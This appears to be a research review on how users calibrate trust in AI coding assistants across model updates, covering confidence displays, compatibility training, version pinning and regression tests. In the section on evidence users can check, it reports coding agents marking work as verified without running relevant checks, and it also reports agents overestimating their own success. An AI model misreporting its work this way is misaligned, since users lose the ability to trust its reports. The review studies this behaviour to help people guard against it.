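An update can also change how an agent does its work. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), the average number of tool operations fell from 24.4 with GPT-5.4 to 12.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 relied far more than Opus 4.6 on a command that reads only selected lines of a file.

Developers who watch an agent for early signs of trouble have learned what a normal run looks like. If the old model usually took 24 steps and the new one usually takes 12, a 12-step run that might once have meant the agent had skipped something is now normal. Developers have to relearn what a normal run looks like even if the agent is just as reliable as before.

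The same study found that the program around the model strongly influences how the model reads and edits code. Some of what looks like a model's habit comes from the program and may survive an update, which is a reason to treat knowledge of the product separately from knowledge of the model. Users' own habits also seem to survive. The time people let Claude Code work alone grew smoothly across model releases, so they may carry their willingness to leave it alone over to a new model, whether or not that is warranted.

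### What lasts longest

Domain knowledge probably carries over best to a new model. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, which was in effect a small test of what people bring to an unfamiliar assistant, knowledge of Python helped, while experience with other agents made no measurable difference.

Ways of checking an assistant's work also carry over to a new model if they test the work itself. Running a migration on a copy of the database is just as informative whichever model wrote the migration. Looking for clumsy code works only while the model's bad code is clumsy, so it is specific to a version, even though it feels like a general skill.

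Users keep their domain knowledge when a model is updated, but they can lose it through lack of practice. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* points to aviation, where people have lost manual skills after handing work over to automation. A developer who hasn't written a migration herself for two years may be worse at checking one.

General knowledge of assistants varies more than the table suggests in how long it stays true. Beliefs about how assistants go wrong, such as that they overstate what they have done, have a fair chance of holding across several models. Beliefs about what assistants can't do go out of date much faster. For example, "Agents are bad at big tasks" described only the models of one autumn, though it is worded as a general claim.

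### How much should old evidence count?

Suppose the old model wrote 50 sets of tests for a developer and got 48 right. After an update, she checks the first five sets from the new model and finds that only two are right. Her estimate of its reliability depends on how much she thinks the old results still count:

| Weight given to each old result | Successes | Results | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
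| Full | 48 + 2 = 50 | 50 + 5 = 55 | 91% |
| One-fifth | 9.6 + 2 = 11.6 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 77% |
| None | 2 | 5 | 40% |

Under the earlier assumptions, checking tests is worthwhile when reliability is below 87.5%. If she gave her experience with the old model full weight, she would still skip the checks after seeing three failures in five. She would start checking again if she gave that experience one-fifth weight, or any weight below about 56%.

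She can use the new results to decide how much weight to give the old record. If the agent were still 96% reliable, three or more failures would occur in only about one in 1,700 batches of five tasks. Unless those five tasks were unusually hard, the update has almost certainly changed something, and the old record deserves very little weight.

If all five new results had been right, she would have had more reason to use the old record. Five successes alone can't rule out a failure rate as high as 45%, but adding the old results at one-fifth weight gives an estimated success rate of about 97%, so she could reasonably go back to occasional spot checks. A user can sensibly start by giving the old results a moderate weight, then cut it sharply if the new results look different. If she has kept notes through earlier updates, she can base the starting weight on how far her estimates moved each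 time.

She should set the weight separately for each kind of task. Three bad sets of tests are a reason to recheck everything the agent does, but she can't tell from them how much worse its documentation has become, if at all.

### Relearning before the next release

A new version of Opus arrives about every two months, and whether a user can relearn when to trust it before the next one depends mostly on how often she does the task. By the more lenient of the earlier calculations, she needs to see seven sets of tests in a row with no errors before she can stop checking them. If she asks for several sets a day, that takes two or three days.

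For migrations she needs 31 clean results, which would take seven months at one a week. Old evidence shortens this only if it keeps most of its value. Suppose she checks eight clean migrations between updates, and each update halves the weight of everything before it. Her record is then worth 8 + 4 + 2 + … results, which never exceeds 16. She would reach 31 only if each update preserved about three-quarters of the value of her earlier evidence and the agent made no mistakes.

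Staying with one version gives her more time, but it may still not be enough. Hyungjin Lukas Kim cites trackers' estimates that a model lasts 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. If the model lasts six months, she would check only about 26 migrations, fewer than the 31 she needs. If it lasts a year, she would reach 31 with about five months left to benefit from it.

She will probably feel comfortable with the new model much sooner than that. The users in Zhu and colleagues' logs settled on their wording within about five sessions, which a daily user reaches in a week at most. By then she may have seen the model write one migration. Migrations are so rare and risky that she may never know any version well enough to stop checking its work, so what would help her most is a good test, run on a copy of the database, that she can reuse with every later model.

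## What can developers do to support well-calibrated trust?

Developers can help users decide which outputs to check in their daily use of an assistant. When developers replace the model, they can also limit how much of users' experience goes out of date and help them find out what has changed.

Developers can help in daily use by showing how confident the assistant is in each output, but this only works if the display has discrimination. In the earlier example, a display that put "79%" beside every result would be perfectly calibrated, but users couldn't use it to decide which tasks to check. They could if it put "98%" beside the A tasks and "60%" beside the B tasks.

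### Confidence displays

The largest test of this idea used records from JetBrains code editors. In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) studied a model that suggests code at the cursor. The model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and the researchers averaged these probabilities to get its confidence in a suggestion. They then fitted a curve that converts this average into a better-calibrated probability, and tested the result on 24.8 million suggestions from the first half of 2025, of which users accepted 26%.

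The table compares these predictions with a simple alternative, which is to predict the average acceptance rate every time:

| Prediction | Calibration error | Mean squared error | Gain over predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.301 | 0.300 | −56% |
| One curve for everybody | 0.092 | 0.195 | −1.5% |
| A curve for each person | 0.066 | 0.166 | +2.0% |

The shared curve removed most of the calibration error, but its predictions were still slightly worse than predicting 26% every time. This isn't very surprising, because a curve of this kind turns higher scores into higher probabilities, which keeps the suggestions in the same order and so can't improve discrimination.

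Fitting a curve to each person's own history improved predictions slightly, by 0.9% for the least active users and 2.4% for the most active. Fitting a separate curve to each person on each project made predictions 4% worse than the average when there was little data. Even a 2.4% gain is probably too small for a user to notice, and results varied so much between people that many would have done better with their own average. A new model would presumably need a new curve, so users would have to build up the data again after each update.

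Koohestani and colleagues measured acceptance rather than correctness, and they point out that earlier studies had more success predicting whether code would pass its tests. Their result is therefore evidence against using this kind of confidence to predict what developers will keep, but weaker evidence about whether it can find mistakes.

They also asked 153 professional developers about two designs that used colour to mark less reliable code. The median rating for usefulness was 3 out of 5 for both. When asked to choose, 51% preferred the design for longer generated code, 37% preferred the one for completions at the cursor, and 12% rejected both. The developers mildly liked the idea, but they saw only static pictures, so the survey doesn't show whether the designs would improve their decisions.

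An earlier experiment did have people work with highlighted code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three pieces of faulty code written by Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022. Each programmer corrected one piece without highlights, one with highlights on tokens the model had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens a programmer would probably need to edit. The researchers had identified this last set by recording what other programmers changed when correcting the same code.

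| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit of 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens didn't help. When a model names a variable, it can choose among many good names, so each gets a low probability even though none would be a mistake. When the highlights instead marked tokens people were likely to edit, people added less code than they did without highlights and finished faster than with the low-probability highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, so the experiment didn't show that highlighting made people's work more accurate.

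It was also a favourable test, because the researchers already knew what other programmers had changed. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Even in the experiment, the highlights could miss a fault. In one task they marked a stray zero, and deleting it made the code pass all the supplied tests but left it wrong in a rare case the tests didn't cover. And since all the code was faulty, the experiment couldn't show whether highlights help people recognise code they can safely leave alone.

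### Can an agent judge its own work?

Developers now often delegate whole tasks to agents, which can state how confident they are. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how reliable such estimates are. They had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked a second copy of each model to inspect the result and estimate the chance that it was correct.

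| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Discrimination (guessing = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column shows how often a model gave a successful attempt a higher estimate than a failed one. A user could correct for the overconfidence by subtracting about 40 points, but she would still have almost no idea which results to check.

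Telling the second copy to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, this instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, so discrimination did not improve. With the other two models, it lowered the estimates for bad work more, and discrimination rose to 57% for Gemini and 64% for Claude, but with 100 tasks these gains could be due to chance. The models also did slightly better when they estimated the chance of success before seeing any solution. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking solution makes the models more confident, as it often does people.

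Newer methods predict whether an agent will succeed without relying on its stated opinion. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) uses a second, much smaller model to predict whether an agent's code will run, and can return doubtful work with a low-confidence flag. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) predicts success from the agent's internal activity as it chooses its actions. Both methods aim at discrimination, which is what a user needs, but neither was tested with users. The first also counts any code that runs without crashing as a success, so it doesn't seem designed to catch the silent faults that users find hardest to notice.

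*SWE-chat* (2026) examined real sessions and found that agents rarely signalled uncertainty. Agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. Users typically found errors only when they inspected the work themselves.

### Evidence that the user can check

An assistant can also make its work easier to check. After a database migration, it might explain that it took care to preserve every index, or it might list the indexes before and after. The explanation may reassure the user even when an index is missing, while the list would reveal the problem.

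*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that explanations rarely helped a person and an AI do better together than either could alone, unless the explanation helped the person verify the answer. It recommends putting evidence beside the claim it supports, because a complete log can bury the one relevant event among thousands of lines. This helps give developers the bounded, observable and reversible agents they want.

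Evidence has to be reliable as well as visible. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak reviewers could audit the work of stronger coding agents. The reviewers appear to have been AI models, so the results may not apply to people. When they received well-organised evidence that nobody had checked, they caught more faulty work but also rejected more good work, and were not much better at telling the two apart.

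When the reviewers received results from each project's official tests, five of the six improved on both counts, and two judged all 122 pieces of work correctly. But a new change seldom has official tests in practice, so Guo and colleagues also tried automatically generated tests and checks for coding errors. On work by GPT-5.4, this method caught 76% of the faulty results but rejected 66% of the good ones, which is only slightly better than rejecting 70% of everything at random.

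If the same agent writes the code and the tests, its tests may repeat mistakes in the code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that such tests no longer count as independent evidence. A developer can restore some independence by writing down, before the agent starts, what the tests should cover, but the paper reports that developers rarely prepare tests in advance.

Some false assurances would be easy to prevent. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) looked for runs in which a coding agent had marked its work as verified without running a relevant check after its last code change. It confirmed 22 such cases in 510 runs of one version of an agent system and 32 in 510 runs of another. A coding tool already records when tests run and when files change, so it could show "tests last ran before the final edit" without judging the code. Nobody seems to have tested whether users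 would act on such a notice.

### Checks that force attention

A user may ignore even good evidence if she is approving results out of habit. Some designs therefore make her think before she can continue. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, and they resemble the checklists that pilots and surgeons use. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that such designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but that people tended to dislike the most effective ones.

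Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan. A second had to consider how the result would differ if a step changed. A third did both, and a control group did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who considered "what if" questions. However, neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the results don't show that either exercise is better than none. Participants still found the "what if" questions more helpful, so people's stated preferences are a poor guide to which check a company should adopt.

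The paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict this result. It ranks the four groups' accuracy in the opposite order, and the people who looked for assumptions did worst, significantly worse than the control group. It also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors. Accidentally swapping right and wrong answers in the analysis would explain both reversals. If that happened, looking for assumptions did beat having no check, but until this is settled, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

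Developers can force closer attention by making people write the code themselves. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared an agent that wrote code for its users with a chatbot that made them write their own. People with the agent were more productive, but they understood their code less well when tested on answering questions about it and extending it without AI. The study didn't measure how well they judged the AI's work, but people who don't understand their code will probably find it harder to spot a fault in it.

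Companies could keep using coding agents while asking developers to understand the changes they submit. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) suggests that a reviewer ask the developer to explain a central mechanism of a change or predict how it will handle an unusual case. A developer who can't do so learns that she should look at the code again, even if it passes its tests. The proposal still needs testing in everyday work.

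People would probably learn to click through a question that appears after every output, as they do with permission prompts. It would make more sense to save such questions for tasks like migrations, where a careful check is worth half an hour.

### A record of the user's own results

Because people learn when to trust an assistant in the context of their own work, a user's own history may help her more than any general score. In *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 developers in 2022 about how they decided whether to trust these tools. They then showed 12 other developers possible designs, including a dashboard of personal usage statistics, indicators of each suggestion's quality, and controls for telling the assistant what they wanted. Wang and colleagues considered all three promising, but they only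 collected developers' opinions and didn't test whether the designs improved anyone's decisions.

The details of such a dashboard would matter a great deal. Suppose a developer has accepted 60 migrations from an agent but carefully checked only 12, finding no faults. If the dashboard shows "60 of 60 accepted", the agent looks almost perfect. Showing "12 checked, no faults found" would rightly reassure her much less, because 12 clean results can't rule out a failure rate as high as 22%.

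The record would also mislead her if she checked only the results that looked suspicious, because it would overstate how often the agent fails. A tool could avoid this by picking some results at random for her to check and estimating the failure rate from those alone. It would have to keep separate records for each kind of task and each model version, and update an entry when a fault was found weeks later.

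### Training a new model to keep old successes

When a company updates the model, it can try to preserve the successes that people rely on. A model learns by adjusting itself to reduce its "loss", a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Ordinary training treats an error on a given case the same way whether or not the previous version made it. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

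L_c = L + λ · D

Here L is the ordinary loss. D, the dissonance, equals L on cases the old model got right and zero on all others. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much extra weight to give the cases the old model got right.

Suppose the new model gives the right answer a probability of 20%. With the usual logarithmic loss, L is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If the old model was wrong about this case too, the total loss stays at 1.6. But if the old model was right and λ is 2, the total is 1.6 + 2 × 1.6 = 4.8, so the error counts three times as much in training. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training.

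Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities. Imitating them everywhere teaches the new model the old one's mistakes, so another version imitates them only where the old model was right.

Raising λ increases compatibility but usually lowers accuracy. In tests on classifiers that predict reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, compatibility rose considerably before accuracy fell much. After that, further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more. A company could therefore train several candidates with different values of λ and choose the one with the highest λ before accuracy starts to fall steeply.

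The extra penalty treats every old success as equally important, but a particular user depends on only some of them. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises a system's accuracy from 70% to 90% overall but lowers it to 60% on facial moles, so the update is bad for this doctor. Their personalised loss is:

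(1 − λ)(a · G + b · H) + λ(c · G′ + d · H′)

G is the loss on everybody's cases and H is the loss on one user's own cases. G′ and H′ are the same losses restricted to cases that the old model got right. The weights a, b, c and d control how much training favours that user. Setting b and d to zero removes the personalisation.

Martinez and colleagues measured the gain as the area under the curve that plots accuracy against compatibility. In a test with ten students, where the system predicted whether each would answer a question correctly, the method they chose for each student improved this measure by 23% on average. One student's result rose by about 300%, while three got slightly worse. The test shows that a model can fit a person's history better, but because the students didn't use the predictions, it doesn't show whether the person then makes better decisions.

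The history would also have to show which results a developer doesn't check, because an update hurts her most on those tasks. A log of her requests shows only what she asks for. A company would have to give the unchecked tasks extra weight, and it could identify them only by recording what she checks or by asking her.

### Compatibility training for language models

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Apple, adapts the idea for language models. It studies models that a company fine-tunes for one task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. After an update, the researchers train the new adapter further. For each token, this training keeps the adapter close to the new model if it predicts the token correctly and pulls it towards the old model if it doesn't.

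The table shows some of the results, with new errors as a share of all questions:

| Update and test | New errors, ordinary update | New errors with MUSCLE | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, everyday situations | 10.3% | 6.1% | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, school mathematics | 5.9% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, everyday situations | 3.1% | 3.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
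| Phi 1 to 1.5, school mathematics | 2.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% | 27.0% |

In the first two rows, the method both reduced new errors and raised accuracy. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the new model combined knowledge from both versions, although some of the gain may have come from the extra training. The method helped most when the two versions were about equally accurate. In the last row, the old model had solved only 3% of the problems, so the new model could learn little from it, and accuracy fell.

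They also argue that when the old and new versions of a model are both wrong, the new one should repeat the old mistake, because users may have learned to cope with it. This is reasonable for tasks that people check, since a familiar mistake is easier to catch than a new one. But preserving mistakes could also preserve the old model's biases, a risk the researchers acknowledge but didn't study.

The experiments used small models from 2023 and earlier, each trained for a single task. A general assistant handles far more kinds of request, and many of them have no single right answer to count new errors against. The researchers also did not test the method with people. Bansal and colleagues' box-sorting game remains the main evidence that a more compatible update improves decisions.

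### Pinning and overlap periods

A company that doesn't train for compatibility can still give users time to adjust. Pinning an assistant to one version lets a user choose when to switch, provided the company keeps that version available and unchanged. Chishti and colleagues found it hard to verify that a version was unchanged in Claude's web interface, which showed a model's name but no permanent identifier for the exact version.

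Pinning the old model doesn't teach the user anything about the new one, so she may be just as unprepared when the old one disappears. An overlap period, when both models are available, is more useful because she can give them the same tasks. If the new model fails at something the old one used to do, she can rerun the old one to see whether its earlier success was luck. She can also keep using the old model for migrations while she tries the new one on tests. No study seems to have measured how long an overlap users need or how many would use it to compare the models.

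### Tests from the user's own work

An overlap is most valuable to a user who has saved some tasks for comparison. If a developer has kept 31 old migrations and copies of the databases they ran on, she can have the new model attempt all of them in a day, instead of waiting seven months for 31 new ones.

She needs an automatic way to check the results, because 31 checks of half an hour each would take more than 15 hours. The set should also include tasks that the old model got wrong. If she saves only tasks it got right, she can find out what got worse but not what improved, and she may keep checking tasks that no longer need checking.

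Chishti and colleagues propose a formal version of this for companies that build software on language models. The company writes down what the model must do, groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and blocks an update if any group falls below its threshold. In their example, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, structured data must always have the right format, and generated code must have no security violations. Because the thresholds are separate, an update that improves database code is still blocked if it introduces a security problem.

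It is harder to decide how many saved tasks to rerun and how many failures should prompt an investigation. Suppose a developer saves 20 tasks of a kind that the old model got right 98% of the time, and decides to investigate if the new model fails three or more. If the new model gets only 80% of such tasks right, she will notice the drop about 79% of the time, and if nothing has changed, she will have a false alarm less than 1% of the time. But if reliability has fallen only to 90%, she will notice just 32% of the time. She could tolerate that smaller drop when working on her tests, but it would be a serious problem for her migrations.

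In a small trial, Chishti and colleagues used a set of tests to find failures that an overall score would have hidden, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to tell whether such a set covers enough. Hyungjin Lukas Kim's study of projects replacing retiring models suggests that few try this kind of testing.

### Change notes and warnings

If companies told users what had got worse, users wouldn't have to discover every change for themselves. Chishti and colleagues report that companies describe general improvements in release notes but rarely disclose regressions. In the earlier example, if the release notes included how much worse the assistant had got at A tasks and how much better at B tasks, the experienced user could switch to checking A, which would cut her time from 650 minutes to 270.

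For a user with an unusual database, a release note like "improved reasoning and coding" would be worse than no note, because it would encourage her to check less. But even an honest company can report only on the tasks it tests, and its results for "database code" may not apply to her database. Companies may also be reluctant to disclose what a new model does badly. It is unclear whether users would read such notes and change what they check.

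When an update may have broken an answer, a warning beside it would be even more convenient. Sheng and Lu tested several signals that might predict these cases in small models. Some measured the new model's uncertainty, and others measured how differently the two versions treated the same text.

No single signal worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparing the new model with the old one helped more often with code and harder mathematics, but the results varied between updates. Combining several comparisons seldom improved on the best single comparison.

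The predictions also got worse under realistic conditions, where a company usually doesn't know which of the old model's answers were right. Among multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence ranked a question it now got wrong as riskier than one it still got right 82–85% of the time. Across all questions on the same test, the figure fell to 59–63%. Low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong.

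Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This clearly helped in only one of their three examples, where it raised the share of 164 programming problems solved correctly by 1.8 percentage points. The published percentages imply that the method flagged about 16 problems and fixed five of the 17 that the update had broken, but got two wrong that the new model had solved. If a company had shown users those flags as warnings, about 11 of the 16 would have been false alarms, and users would have had no warning about the other 12 broken answers. The researchers also chose the risk signal after seeing the results, so a real system would probably do worse.

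For now, it makes more sense to warn users about kinds of task than about individual answers. A company can use ordinary test results to support a warning such as "Check database migrations again after this update," which tells users what to do. Warnings on individual answers could do harm if users assumed that answers without one were safe.

### Does preserving old behaviour slow improvement?

The main objection to compatibility, that it makes companies hold back better models for the sake of people's habits, applies mostly to companies that try to preserve nearly everything. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, the most compatible classifiers did lose accuracy, but the initial gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly. MUSCLE sometimes improved both.

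Even when compatibility does cost accuracy, users may come out ahead. Suppose the company in our example could instead release a more compatible model, which gets 98% of A tasks and 78% of B tasks right. Its average is 88%, slightly below the other model's 89.5%. These are the total minutes per 100 tasks for different users:

| User | Compatible model (88%) | Incompatible model (89.5%) |
|---|---|---|
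| Experienced, keeps checking only B | 290 | 650 |
| Experienced, has relearned what to check | 290 | 270 |
| New, knows only the average | 480 | 420 |

An experienced user who needs 100 tasks to relearn loses 360 minutes with the incompatible model. She then gains 20 minutes on every further 100 tasks, so she would need another 1,800 tasks to make up the loss. If the next incompatible update arrives before then, she will not have made it up.

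New users, by contrast, have no habits to protect, and the incompatible model saves them an hour per 100 tasks. A company whose users are mostly new, or whose new model is far better than the old one, therefore has good reason to accept some disruption. It can also reduce the conflict between new and experienced users by offering both models for a while, although running both costs more.

Users lose most when a model becomes less reliable on tasks they have stopped checking, so a company doesn't have to make a new model succeed everywhere the old one did. It can let the model change freely on tasks that nearly everyone still checks and put most of its effort into avoiding new errors on the rest. To do that, it needs to know which tasks its users check, which it can't learn from acceptance rates.
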